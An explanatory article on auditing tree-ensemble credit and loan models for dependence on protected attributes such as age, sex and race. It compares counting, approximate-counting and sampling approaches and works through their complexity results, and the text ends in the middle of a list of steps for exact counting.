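# Approximate model counting for measuring how often tree ensembles depend on protected attributes

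## What do tree ensembles, protected attributes and counting have to do with each other?

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. Lenders, insurers and other firms that keep their data in tables use these models to decide, for instance, who gets a loan or what a policy costs. Some columns in those tables are protected attributes, such as sex, race or age, on which the decision should not depend. A trained ensemble may depend on them anyway, and it is natural to want to measure how often it does.

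How often a model depends on a protected attribute is unusually well defined for tree ensembles. Each tree only compares features with fixed thresholds, so the model divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions and gives one constant output in each. Measuring how often the output changes when only a person's sex or age changes therefore amounts to counting regions. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied a very similar problem called model counting, which is counting the solutions of a logical formula.

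### Trees, leaves and scores

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no tests. Suppose a lender uses one with three tests. The first is whether the applicant is under 40. If so, the next test is whether income is at least 300; otherwise, it is whether savings are at least 50. A yes on either of these tests leads to a leaf marked "approve", and a no leads to a leaf marked "refuse".

In practice, the leaves of trained trees hold numbers. A single tree is easy to read but rarely very accurate, so practitioners train tens or hundreds of trees and combine their numbers. Boosting builds the trees one after another. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of retail banking customers, describes how each new weak learner (here a small tree) is added to reduce a loss, a measure of the remaining error. The model's score is the sum of the leaf values. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes the best-known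 software for boosting. A random forest grows its trees independently, each on a random resample of the data, and averages their outputs.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) works through a boosted loan model with three trees and three features: income from 0 to 1,000, race as a code from 0 to 4, and age from 0 to 100. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 lands in leaves worth 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, which add up to a score of 2.27. Any other applicant with an income from 300 up to 600, a race code below 2 and an age below 50 lands in the same three leaves and gets the same score.

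To turn a boosted score into a probability, the model applies the sigmoid function:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and the applicant above, at 2.27, comes out at about 91%. The usual rule is to approve above 50%, that is, whenever the score is positive. The curve flattens towards the ends. Going from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 10, so the same gap in score can mean quite different gaps in probability. (A forest needs no sigmoid. Its average is already on the probability scale.)

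Tree ensembles suit credit data well. The data mix numbers with categories, have missing values, and relate to default in nonlinear ways, which is why *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) uses boosted trees as a baseline. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) points out that the models' sudden jumps at thresholds match features such as grade bands and debt-ratio cut-offs. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that gradient boosting made up 32% of all reported AI use cases. Transformer-based models, the family behind chatbots, came second with 10%.

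Tree ensembles' lead in accuracy is less secure than it was. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classification methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and the newest neural networks pretrained on large collections of tables did best on average. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and a pretrained neural network on a much wider collection of 3,030 datasets and found no dominant winner. The case for auditing tree ensembles therefore rests more on how many are in use than on their accuracy.

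### Two ideas of fairness to the individual

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the standard definition of individual fairness, under which people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar treatment. The classifier assigns each person a probability for each outcome. A distance measures how different two people are with respect to the task, with 0 meaning they are alike, and the difference between their outcome probabilities must never exceed that distance. For example, the chances of approval for two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points.

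However, someone has to supply the distance. Dwork and colleagues consider this one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and suggest that a regulator might impose a distance or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) needs much less, because it compares only inputs that are identical except for the protected attributes and checks whether the decision differs. An input whose decision changes in this way is a discriminatory instance, and the causal discrimination score is the fraction of all possible inputs that are discriminatory instances. For example, changing only the defendant's race might change the recommended sentence for 13% of possible defendants. In Dwork's terms, this approach puts two people at distance zero whenever they differ only in protected attributes, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020)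 accordingly treats individual fairness as a generalisation of causal discrimination.

In this definition, "causal" refers only to an experiment on the software, in which the tester changes one input, runs the program again and looks at the output. It doesn't refer to whether a person's sex affects their income in the world.

Galhotra and colleagues assume that every feature takes values from a list, so a tester must first sort continuous features into bins, such as ages below and above 40. In a tree ensemble, the thresholds already define these bins, and nothing is lost by using them because the score cannot change between adjacent thresholds.

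The small loan tree fails the test in half of all cases:

| Income at least 300 | Savings at least 50 | Decision if under 40 | Decision if 40 or over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | approve | refuse |
| no | yes | refuse | approve |
| no | no | refuse | refuse |

In the two middle rows, age alone determines the outcome. Each row represents two inputs, one younger and one older applicant, so four of the eight inputs are discriminatory instances and the score is 50%.

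Group measures of fairness compare approval rates between groups. If a lender approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of the rest, the gap is ten percentage points. Individual fairness compares the decisions for two similar applicants, and causal discrimination compares the decisions for two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute. Whether such pairs are treated differently cannot be read from the groups' approval rates.

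The group gap and the causal discrimination score can differ widely. The loan tree approves two of the four younger profiles and two of the four older ones, so if all profiles are equally common, the group gap is zero, while the causal discrimination score is 50%. Conversely, Galhotra and colleagues describe a lender whose software uses only income and savings, in a population where older people tend to have more of both. The software approves older applicants more often, but changing an applicant's age alone would never change the decision. A causal discrimination score of zero therefore does not rule out unequal outcomes between groups, and someone worried about proxies (features that stand in for the protected one) needs a different measurement.

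### Why one counterexample is not enough

Most verification tools for tree ensembles answer a yes/no question. They either prove that no two inputs differing only in protected attributes get different decisions, or return a pair that does. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) regard this yes/no answer as the main shortcoming of earlier work, including their own group's.

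A single pair proves that the model depends on the protected attribute somewhere, but it doesn't show how often. Suppose two models have a million regions each. One has three violating regions (regions where changing only protected attributes changes the output enough to matter), and the other has 400,000. The tool returns one pair for each, so the two reports look alike. If a developer retrains the second model and reduces the number to 50,000, the tool again returns one pair, which doesn't show the improvement. Zhao and colleagues add that most of the benchmark systems in this area are unfair in this sense. If so, the yes/no answer is the same for most models and is little use for choosing between them.

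### Counting solutions

Model counting supplies the missing number. "Model" has an unfortunate second meaning in logic: it is an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes a formula true, and has nothing to do with a trained classifier. The loan tree's approvals, written as a formula in three variables, are

(young AND income) OR (NOT young AND savings)

where "income" and "savings" are true if the applicant passes the respective test. Three variables allow eight assignments. If "young" is true, "income" must be true and "savings" can be either, which gives two solutions. If "young" is false, "savings" must be true and "income" can be either, which gives two more. The model count is 4.

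A formula for the violations works the same way. The decision depends on age exactly when one of the two financial tests succeeds and the other fails:

(income AND NOT savings) OR (NOT income AND savings)

Two combinations of "income" and "savings" satisfy this, and "young" can take either value in both, so the count is again 4. Dividing by 8 gives the 50% in the table.

Listing every case quickly becomes impractical. An ensemble with ten features and nine thresholds on each has ten intervals per feature, and therefore ten billion regions. A practical method has to get the count without visiting them all, and complexity theory suggests this will be hard. NP is the class of yes/no problems where a proposed solution is quick to check, such as whether a formula has any solution at all. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions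 there are. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that exact model counting is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in that class (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, *Approximate Model Counting*). An efficient exact method for all formulas is therefore unlikely to exist.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If a formula is a list of alternatives joined by OR, like the two above, satisfying any alternative that does not contradict itself gives a solution. Counting all the solutions of such formulas is nevertheless #P-complete. Adding up the counts for each alternative does not work in general, because alternatives may overlap and shared solutions would be counted more than once. (The alternatives in the loan formulas exclude each other, which is why 2 + 2 gave the right answer.) For tree ensembles, even finding one violating pair is NP-hard, according to a proof that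 Naik and colleagues cite. They also note that solvers that look for one solution routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, while model counters can only handle much smaller ones.

An approximate count is often good enough if its error comes with a guarantee. The usual (ε, δ) guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within a factor 1 ± ε of the true count. Say a model has 10,000 violating regions, and the user sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then each run has at least a 95% chance of returning a number between 9,000 and 11,000. (Chakraborty and colleagues set the lower limit by dividing by 1 + ε, which makes it about 9,091.) The probability comes from the algorithm's random choices, so the guarantee holds for any fixed classifier and requires no assumption about who applies for loans. Because the error is relative, the same settings give a range of 90 to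 110 for a model with 100 violating regions.

### Three routes to the number

The first approach is to count exactly, either by translating the ensemble into a form in which counting is easy or by enumerating the violating parts of the input space one by one. BoxQTE, Zhao and colleagues' tool, uses enumeration and still gives lower and upper bounds on the violating share if the user stops it early.

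Approximate counting returns an estimate with an (ε, δ) guarantee instead of an exact count, which lets it handle much larger problems. Chakraborty and colleagues report that by 2019 the best general-purpose approximate counters could handle some formulas with half a million variables in under two hours, with 99% confidence that the answer was within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. XCount, which Naik and colleagues built for tree ensembles, splits the problem into overlapping pieces and estimates the size of their union.

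The last approach is sampling, which needs no logic. Themis, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, draws inputs at random, tries the other values of the protected attributes on each, and records the share of draws for which the decision changes. It stops when the margin of error, z·√(p(1 − p)/r), is small enough, where p is the share so far, r is the number of draws, and z is a constant that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes at most about 9,600 draws (the worst case is p = 0.5), however many regions the model has. But the margin is absolute, so if only one input in a million is a discriminatory instance, 9,600 draws will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be zero.

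## What exactly is being counted?

XCount computes C(S, d, G), the number of regions in which changing only the protected attributes in a set S can move the score by more than G. The change may alter the answers to at most d threshold tests. BoxQTE instead measures the share of possible inputs whose decision stays the same however the protected attributes change. A model can do badly on one measure and perfectly on the other.

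### From thresholds to regions

Naik and colleagues start by collecting every threshold the trees use and sorting them by feature. Their running example is an ensemble of two small trees with two features, the first of which is protected. The trees compare the protected feature with 3 and 4, and the other feature with 2 and 3.

Each threshold then becomes a variable that is 1 if the input is below the threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, an input might have the value 3.5 on the protected feature and 1 on the other. Because 3.5 is not below 3 but is below 4, the code for the protected feature is 01. Because 1 is below both 2 and 3, the code for the other feature is 11. All inputs with these codes have the same result on every test in both trees, so they get the same score.

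Some codes are impossible. A number below 3 is also below 4, so the protected feature can never have the code 10. Naik and colleagues exclude such codes with an ordering constraint: if a variable is 1, the variables for all higher thresholds of the same feature must be 1 too. Two thresholds then leave three codes: 11 (below 3), 01 (from 3 up to 4) and 00 (4 or more). In general a feature with m thresholds has m + 1 intervals, and for k features

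number of regions = (m₁ + 1) × (m₂ + 1) × … × (m_k + 1)

The two-tree model has 3 × 3 = 9 regions, but its four yes/no variables have 16 combinations. The difference grows quickly with the number of variables. The earlier example has ten billion regions, but its 90 variables have more than 10²⁷ combinations. Without the ordering constraint, nearly all the combinations a counter considers would describe inputs that cannot exist.

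The grid is often finer than necessary. In the three-tree loan model of Zhao and colleagues, the first tree gives the same value to everyone with a race code of 2 or more, whatever their income. The grid still separates these people at an income of 300, because the same tree uses that threshold for everyone else. BoxQTE uses larger blocks, which can each cover several grid regions. Each block contains all the inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree.

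### The three conditions

A region b is violating if there is another region b′ such that:

1. b and b′ have the same code for every feature outside S.
2. Their codes differ in at most d variables.
3. Their scores differ by more than G.

C(S, d, G) is the number of regions b that have at least one such b′. Each of these regions counts once, no matter how many partners it has.

In the two-tree example, Naik and colleagues set d = 1 and G = 80. When the second feature is below 2, the score is 70 if the protected feature is below 3 and −15 if it is from 3 up to 4. One tree contributes 30 in both cases, while the other contributes 40 in the first and −45 in the second. The two regions differ only in the test "is the protected feature below 3?", and their scores differ by 85, so each is a partner for the other. No other region has a partner, so C = 2.

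The third condition requires the gap to be strictly greater than G, so at G = 85 the count for this model would be zero, because a gap of exactly 85 does not qualify.

### Pairs, regions and volume

The two-tree model has one violating pair and two violating regions, but the two counts can differ much more. Suppose the protected attribute has ten intervals and, for some fixed values of the other features, five intervals get a high score and five get a low one. If every interval may be compared with every other, there are 25 violating pairs but only ten violating regions. Counting pairs gives extra weight to places where the protected attribute has many intervals, and the number of intervals usually reflects how finely the trees split the attribute more than how many inputs the problem affects.

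Pairs and regions are easy to confuse. Taken literally, the pseudocode Naik and colleagues give for their exact baseline counts pairs. It makes a second copy of the protected variables, keeps the cases in which the copy's score is higher by more than G, and counts the solutions over both copies. This gives 1 for the two-tree model, while their definition gives 2. To count regions, the program has to count each setting of the original variables once, however many settings of the copy go with it.

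Measuring volume gives yet another result. Suppose both features in the example run from 0 to 10, so the input space is a square with area 100. The region with score 70 is 3 wide and 2 high, and the region with score −15 is 1 wide and 2 high, so their total area is 8. These violating regions make up 22% of the regions but 8% of the area.

Real models can have very uneven intervals. Naik and colleagues demonstrate XCount on a small model of diabetes data in which the protected feature has thresholds at 0.005, 0.009 and 0.073. The interval from 0.009 to 0.073 is 16 times as wide as the one from 0.005 to 0.009, but both contribute equally to the number of regions.

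Both shares depend on more than the model's behaviour. The volume share depends on the range chosen for each feature. If both features ran from 0 to 100, the same two regions would cover 0.08% of the area but would still make up 22% of the regions.

The region share has the opposite weakness, because it depends on thresholds that may hardly affect the model's output. Suppose training adds a third tree that splits the non-protected feature at 1, with leaf values 0.001 apart. The model behaves almost exactly as before, and the violating area is still 8%. But the grid now has 12 regions, and the new threshold cuts both violating regions in two, so four of the 12 are violating and the share rises from 22% to 33%.

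This matters most when someone compares two models. A raw count of 50,000 violating regions may be better or worse than a count of 40,000 in a model with different thresholds. Naik and colleagues deal with this when they compare four versions of a model that differ in how strongly training penalised complexity: they put the thresholds of all four into one common grid. The counts then refer to the same regions, although the size of each region is still arbitrary. (Neither regions nor volume reflects how many real people have the inputs in question, which is a separate problem.)

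### How far may the protected attribute move?

The bit distance d limits how different the two protected values may be. For a single protected feature, d is the number of intervals that the value may move, so with d = 1 only neighbouring intervals are partners. Naik and colleagues first define d as a Hamming distance over features, where a Hamming distance is the number of positions in which two lists differ. Under that definition, d = 1 would allow any change of age, since age is one feature. But their second condition applies the distance to the threshold variables, and their worked example confirms that d counts intervals.

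For sex coded as 0 or 1 this makes no difference, because there is only one threshold to cross. For age it can hide a great deal. Suppose a model's score rises by 1.5 at age 30 and by another 1.5 at age 60, so that otherwise identical applicants have these scores:

- under 30: −1, or a 27% probability
- from 30 to 59: 0.5, or 62%
- 60 and over: 2, or 88%

A lender that approves above 50% would refuse the youngest group and approve the other two. With d = 1 and G = 2, there is no violation under XCount's definition, because the scores of adjacent groups differ by only 1.5. With d = 2, XCount compares the youngest group with the oldest and counts both, because their scores differ by 3. It doesn't count the middle group at any d, because that group's score is only 1.5 from each of the others, even though changing its age to the youngest would turn its approval into a refusal.

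The more thresholds a model has, the less d = 1 covers. If the same total rise of 3 came in 20 steps of 0.15, a gap above 2 would first appear at d = 14. Adding a threshold with almost no effect can also remove violations. Suppose the two-tree example gains a tree that splits the protected feature at 1, again with leaf values 0.001 apart. The model barely changes, but inputs below 1 are now two tests away from the region with score −15, so they no longer have a partner at d = 1. The violating area falls from 8% to 6%.

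A small d still has advantages. It picks out cases where a small difference in age has a large effect, which some people will find more objectionable than a gradual trend across decades. It also takes less computation, because there are fewer pairs to consider. An age feature with 40 thresholds has 41 intervals, which make 80 ordered pairs of neighbours but 1,640 ordered pairs in all. Naik and colleagues used d = 1 throughout their main experiments. However, the width of a step in years depends on where training put the thresholds, so d = 1 doesn't correspond to any fixed difference in age. Setting d to the number of age thresholds removes the limit, which makes it possible to test whether age matters at all.

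With several protected attributes, d limits the total change across all of them. If S contains sex and age, d = 1 allows a change of sex or a move to the next age interval, but not both.

Categorical features cause more trouble because many data pipelines use one-hot encoding, which replaces each one with a 0/1 column per category. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) reports that the seven categorical features in the Adult dataset become 81 columns. Adult is a US census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

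Suppose race has five categories, each with its own column, and the trees test every column. Changing a person's race switches one column off and another on, so it changes two tests. At d = 1, XCount's definition therefore compares a real person with an input that has no race or two races, and never with a real person of a different race. The trees still score such inputs, and a large gap between the two scores would add to the count.

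Raising d to 2 includes the real comparisons but also more impossible ones. From any one race, 15 other codes lie within two changes, and only four of them are races. The ordering constraint doesn't rule out the rest, because it links thresholds of the same column, and the five columns are separate features. The count also needs a constraint that exactly one of the five columns equals 1. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) describes constraints of this kind for Silva, a program that analyses decision trees. Non-protected categorical features need the same constraint. An occupation feature with 14 categories has 16,384 combinations of its columns, and only 14 of them represent an occupation.

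Other encodings avoid impossible people but have their own problems. Naik and colleagues treat race as one of Adult's 14 features, which suggests a single column of integer codes. In that case, d = 1 compares only categories that the trees' thresholds put next to each other in code order, which may just be alphabetical. XGBoost can also split on categories directly. According to its documentation page *Categorical Data*, such a split tests whether the value equals one category or belongs to a set of them. These tests have no natural order, so a definition based on "below the threshold" doesn't cover them. One could extend it by giving each test a variable and allowing only the codes that real categories produce. If d is then large enough to reach every category from every other, the choice of encoding no longer affects which categories are compared.

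### When is a different score a different outcome?

For boosted trees, the gap G is a difference in scores, not in probabilities. Scores of 3 and 5 correspond to probabilities of 95% and 99%, and a lender would approve both applicants, but the two regions still count as a violation at any G below 2. Scores of −0.9 and 0.9 correspond to 29% and 71%, which are on opposite sides of the usual cut-off, but they differ by only 1.8, so the pair doesn't count at G = 2.

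A suitable value of G also depends on the scale of the leaf values. Naik and colleagues used G = 2 for eight of their ten datasets. For the other two they had to use 0.05, because the leaf values were so small that no pair could differ by more than 2. Near the middle of the scale, a gap of 2 can take a probability from 27% to 73%, while a gap of 0.05 takes it from 50% to about 51%. The size of the effect that counts as "violating" therefore differs greatly between the two groups of experiments. For a random forest whose trees output probabilities, the gap cannot exceed 1, so G has to be below 1.

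Rescaling a model's scores can change the count without changing any decision. If every leaf value in the two-tree model is halved, every score keeps its sign, so every decision at a cut-off of zero stays the same. But the gap of 85 becomes 42.5, and the count at G = 80 drops from 2 to 0.

A score gap can be worth measuring even if no yes/no decision changes, because an insurer may use the score to set a premium and a lender may use it to set an interest rate. For approvals and refusals, though, the natural criterion is whether the decision flips.

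Earlier work from the same group uses that criterion. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) look for two inputs that differ only in protected features, by any amount, where the model gives one a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other a probability of at most 0.5 − p. In their experiments p is 0.15, so one probability must be at least 65% and the other at most 35%.

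Ahmad and colleagues motivate the margin with a toy model that recommends television shows. Changing one feature from 14 to 17 moves the score from −1.1 to 0.7, which flips an unsure "no" to an unsure "yes". Changing another feature from 6 to 8 moves the score from 10.1 to −9.9, which flips an almost certain "yes" to an almost certain "no". They consider the second case much more interesting because it could be far more harmful.

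To use this test on scores, one turns the margin into log-odds:

minimum distance from zero = ln((0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p))

For p = 0.15 this is about 0.62. One score must be at least 0.62 and the other at most −0.62, so they differ by at least 1.24. Every pair that meets this criterion therefore has a score gap above any G less than 1.24. If d is unlimited, XCount's count at such a G is an upper limit on the number of regions where the decision can flip with that margin, though it may be a loose one because it also includes pairs with scores like 3 and 5. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, use the same implication to speed up their search for a violating pair. They add the condition on the gap but keep the two conditions on the individual scores. Replacing XCount's third condition with those two, and allowing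 either region to have the higher score, would give a count based on flips.

### BoxQTE's measure

Zhao and colleagues do measure flips, and they measure them by volume. Their starting point is the model's confidence in its decision, which is the probability of whichever outcome it predicts. An applicant with a 91% probability of approval and an applicant with a 9% probability both get a decision with 91% confidence. An input is violating if its confidence is above a threshold κ and some other input gets the opposite decision, has a different value on at least one protected attribute, and differs on each non-protected feature by no more than a tolerance τ. The fairness measure is then

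1 − (volume of violating inputs) / (volume of all inputs with confidence above κ)

A value of 1 means that no confident decision can flip. Setting κ = 0.5 turns off the confidence filter, and setting τ = 0 requires the non-protected features to be identical. With both settings, one minus the measure is the causal discrimination score, except that it uses volume instead of a count of listed inputs.

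The table applies the rules to four pairs of scores. It assumes the two inputs differ only in one protected threshold test. Each entry gives the inputs that count as violating.

| Scores | Probabilities | XCount, G = 2 | Flip with margin p = 0.15 | BoxQTE, κ = 0.5 | BoxQTE, κ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 6 | 95% and 99.8% | both | neither | neither | neither |
| −0.3 and 0.3 | 43% and 57% | neither | neither | both | neither |
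| −1.1 and 0.7 | 25% and 67% | neither | both | both | only −1.1 |
| 10.1 and −9.9 | above 99.9% and below 0.1% | both | both | both | both |

The third row has an odd entry because BoxQTE's confidence filter applies only to the input under examination, while Ahmad and colleagues' margin applies to both inputs. The applicant with score −1.1 is refused with 75% confidence, which is above the 0.7 threshold, and has a partner with the opposite decision, so this applicant counts. The partner's decision has only 67% confidence, so the filter excludes the partner from both the violating volume and the total.

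The tolerance τ changes what the fairness measure means, because a positive τ can lower the measure even for a model that ignores race. Suppose such a model approves everyone with an income of at least 300, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. With τ = 0, its fairness measure is 1. Now let incomes differ by up to 100, which matches the 10% of a feature's range that Zhao and colleagues use in some of their experiments. An applicant with an income of 250 then has a partner of another race with an income of 320, who gets the opposite decision. Everyone with an income from 200 up to 400 has such a partner, so the measure falls to 0.8.

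Zhao and colleagues include κ partly because a tolerance makes such violations unavoidable when the decision depends on a continuous feature. If the probability climbs gradually around an income of 300, predictions for applicants near the boundary have low confidence, and a higher κ removes them. But if the probability jumps from 20% to 80% at that point, every prediction has 80% confidence, and κ = 0.7 removes nobody. Setting τ = 0 is cleaner for measuring how often a model depends on a protected attribute.

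At τ = 0 and κ = 0.5, Zhao and colleagues report a measure of 0.9183 for age in a model that predicts whether a Portuguese bank's clients will take out a term deposit. This means that changing only a client's age can flip the prediction on about 8.2% of the input volume. In a model of German credit data, changing age can flip the prediction on 0.04% of the volume. For gender in their Adult model, the measure is exactly 1, so changing gender never flips a prediction. Such a model could still have a large C(S, d, G) if changing gender moved many scores from 3 to 6.

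## How are violating regions counted exactly, and why is it hard?

Finding one violating region is easier than counting them all, though both can take impractically long in the worst case. The difficulty of finding one depends on what counts as a violation. Finding a decision that flips is hard even for the simplest trees, while finding a large gap in the score becomes hard only when the trees are three tests deep.

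### Searching for a single violation

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, point out that even ten trees with 64 leaves each have 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations of leaves. Many of these are impossible, such as those that require a person to be both under 30 and over 50, but too many remain to check one by one.

Ahmad and colleagues hand the search to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. They use pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities over yes/no variables with numerical weights, such as 3a + 5b + 8c ≥ 11. The solver has to find two inputs, so each threshold gets one variable per input. Each tree node also gets one variable per input, which is 1 if the input passes through that node. The constraints are:

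1. Each input's threshold variables obey the ordering constraint.
2. The two inputs agree on every non-protected feature.
3. Each input passes through the root of every tree. From any node it goes on to the "yes" child if the test succeeds and to the "no" child otherwise.
4. Each input reaches exactly one leaf in every tree.
5. The leaf values add up to at least 0.62 for one input and at most −0.62 for the other.

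The number 0.62 is the margin p = 0.15 in log-odds. The solver either returns two such inputs or establishes that there are none.

The constraints must use whole numbers, so Ahmad and colleagues multiply each leaf value by a precision factor and round. They round up for the input that needs a high score and down for the one that needs a low score. This makes the constraints slightly easier to satisfy, so an answer of "no violation" is always correct, but a reported pair may fall a little short of the margin. In their experiments, the factor is ten times the number of trees. With 100 trees, each score can fall short by at most 0.101, so an input that should have a probability of at least 65% might have only 63%.

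Devos and colleagues speed up a similar search by removing branches that no relevant input can reach. For a question about men aged 32 or older, for example, they can delete the "yes" branch of a test for age below 23. If the solver still runs out of time, they split the input space at the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable and search each part separately. Varshney and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, and can check ensembles of up to 800 trees with a depth of 8, where depth is the largest number of tests on any path.

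A tool that finds one violating region at a time can count them all by excluding each region it finds and searching again until none remain. A model with 400,000 violating regions would need 400,001 searches, which would take more than four and a half days at one second each.

### Finding a flip is hard even with one test per tree

Varshney and colleagues prove that finding a flip is NP-hard even if every tree has only one test. Their proof starts from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. Subset sum is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

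Take the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11. Each number gets its own yes/no feature and its own tree, which adds the number to the score if the feature is on and adds 0 otherwise. One more tree tests the protected attribute, which is also a yes/no feature, and adds −11.5 if it is off and −10.5 if it is on. Switching features on therefore selects a subset of the numbers. If the subset adds up to s, the two possible scores are

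s − 11.5 and s − 10.5

Since s is a whole number, these have opposite signs only if s = 11. Here 3 + 8 = 11, so the decision flips when the features for 3 and 8 are on and the feature for 5 is off. Any program that can tell whether an ensemble has a flip can therefore solve subset-sum problems.

This proof needs many features and leaf values with many digits. Varshney and colleagues also show that, for one-test trees, the search is fast if the number of non-protected features stays below a fixed limit. Counting is also fast when leaf values have few digits. If they have three decimal places and all totals lie between −10 and 10, there are only 20,001 possible totals, so a program can go through the features one at a time, recording how many settings lead to each total. With 100 features of 50 intervals each, this takes about a hundred million additions, which a computer can do in seconds.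 One-test trees are therefore probably manageable in practice, even though the problem is hard in theory.

Deeper trees are hard even with simple leaf values. Ahmad and colleagues had already proved this for depth 3, using logical formulas in which each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with OR, and a solution makes every clause true. Their construction turns each clause into a tree and adds one more tree for a clause that contains only the protected variable. Each of the M trees adds 1/M to the score when its clause is true and −1 when it is false, so the score is positive only when all the clauses are true. Setting the protected variable to false always makes the score negative, so a flip exists exactly when the original formula has a solution.

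The same construction shows that counting flips is at least as hard as model counting for these formulas. Every solution of the original formula gives two violating regions, one with the protected variable on and one with it off, so halving the number of violating regions gives the number of solutions. Model counting is very hard. Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte (2026), in *Model Counting*, a report on a research meeting, note that it can be used to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problem classes that includes NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems.

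### Finding a gap is easier

Naik and colleagues cite the depth-3 proof as evidence that sensitivity is hard to check, but neither it nor the subset-sum proof applies to XCount's criterion. In both constructions, switching the protected attribute changes the score by the same amount everywhere, which is exactly 1 in the subset-sum example. Whichever numbers are on the list, all 16 regions are violating at G = 0.5 and none are at G = 1.

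How hard the gap criterion is can be worked out separately for each depth. The derivations below assume a single protected attribute.

**Depth 1.** Each tree depends on only one feature, so moving the protected attribute from one interval to another changes the score by the same amount whatever the other features are. The count is therefore

C = (protected intervals that have a partner) × (combinations of the other features)

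For example, the earlier model's score rises by 1.5 at age 30 and again at age 60. Suppose each of its trees has one test. At d = 2 and G = 2, two of its three age intervals have a partner. If the other features have a million combinations, there are two million violating regions, and counting them takes only a few comparisons and a multiplication.

**Depth 2.** Let tree i add a positive whole number uᵢ only if the protected attribute and feature i are both on. With the protected attribute off, the score is 0. With it on, the score is the sum of the selected numbers. The gap therefore exceeds G exactly when the selected numbers add up to more than G. Each such selection gives two violating regions, so

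C = 2 × (number of subsets with a sum above G)

With the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and G = 8, the eight subsets have sums 0, 3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13 and 16. Three of these sums exceed 8, so C = 6. The other five subsets are the ways to pack items weighing 3, 5 and 8 into a knapsack that holds at most 8. Subtracting C/2 from the number of subsets gives the number of ways to pack the knapsack, and counting these is #P-complete. Counting violating regions by gap is therefore #P-hard at depth 2.

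Finding a violation in this ensemble is easy, because it only requires switching everything on and checking whether the total exceeds G. A similar method works for all ensembles of depth 2. For any given change in the protected attribute, the change in the score is a sum of terms that each depend on only one other feature, so a program can choose the best interval for each feature separately.

**At depth 3**, a tree can test the protected attribute and two other features. This is enough to encode any network of points and lines. Each point becomes a yes/no feature, and each line becomes a tree that adds 1 if the protected attribute is on and the features of the line's two endpoints differ. Setting the features divides the points into two groups, and the gap is the number of lines between the groups. Deciding whether some division cuts more than G lines is the maximum-cut problem, which is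 NP-complete. Deciding whether the gap can exceed G is therefore NP-hard at depth 3, even when every leaf value is 0 or 1.

| Depth | Find a flip | Count flips | Find a gap above G | Count gaps above G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | NP-hard | #P-hard | fast | fast |
| 2 | NP-hard | #P-hard | fast | #P-hard |
| 3 or more | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP-hard | #P-hard |

The gap criterion is easier because trees that never test the protected attribute add the same amount to both scores, so their contributions cancel out. Those trees still matter for a flip because they help determine which side of zero each score is on.

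These results also limit what an estimator can do. Suppose an estimate comes with an (ε, δ) guarantee and ε is less than 1. If the true count is zero, the estimate must be zero, and if the true count is positive, the estimate must be positive, except with probability δ. An estimator that was fast on every ensemble would therefore also be a fast randomised test for whether any violation exists. Such a test would make NP equal to RP, the class of yes/no problems with a fast randomised test that never says yes wrongly and finds at least half of the true cases. Most researchers think the two classes are different. If they are right, every estimator of this kind, including XCount, must be slow on some ensembles of depth 3 or more. (The knapsack ensemble isn't one of the obstacles, since fast estimators with this kind of guarantee exist for knapsack counting.)

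The proofs rule out only a method that is fast on every possible ensemble, and training is unlikely to produce the ensembles they use. The proofs therefore don't show that a typical credit model is hard to analyse.

### Adding up the trees as diagrams

Naik and colleagues' exact method uses algebraic decision diagrams (ADDs). An ADD is like a decision tree, with a yes/no variable at each node and a number at the end of each path. But the variables appear in the same order on every path, and identical parts appear only once, so several paths may lead into the same node. A binary decision diagram (BDD) is an ADD with only 0 and 1 at the ends.

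The fixed order makes it easy to add two diagrams. A program starts at the top of both and sets the first variable to 0 in each, which leaves two smaller diagrams to add. It then does the same with the variable set to 1. When it reaches a number in both diagrams, it adds the two numbers. It stores the result for each pair of nodes, so it never repeats an addition. Subtraction works the same way.

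The exact count then takes six steps:

1. Convert each tree into an ADD over the threshold variables and add all the ADDs. The sum gives the score of every region b.
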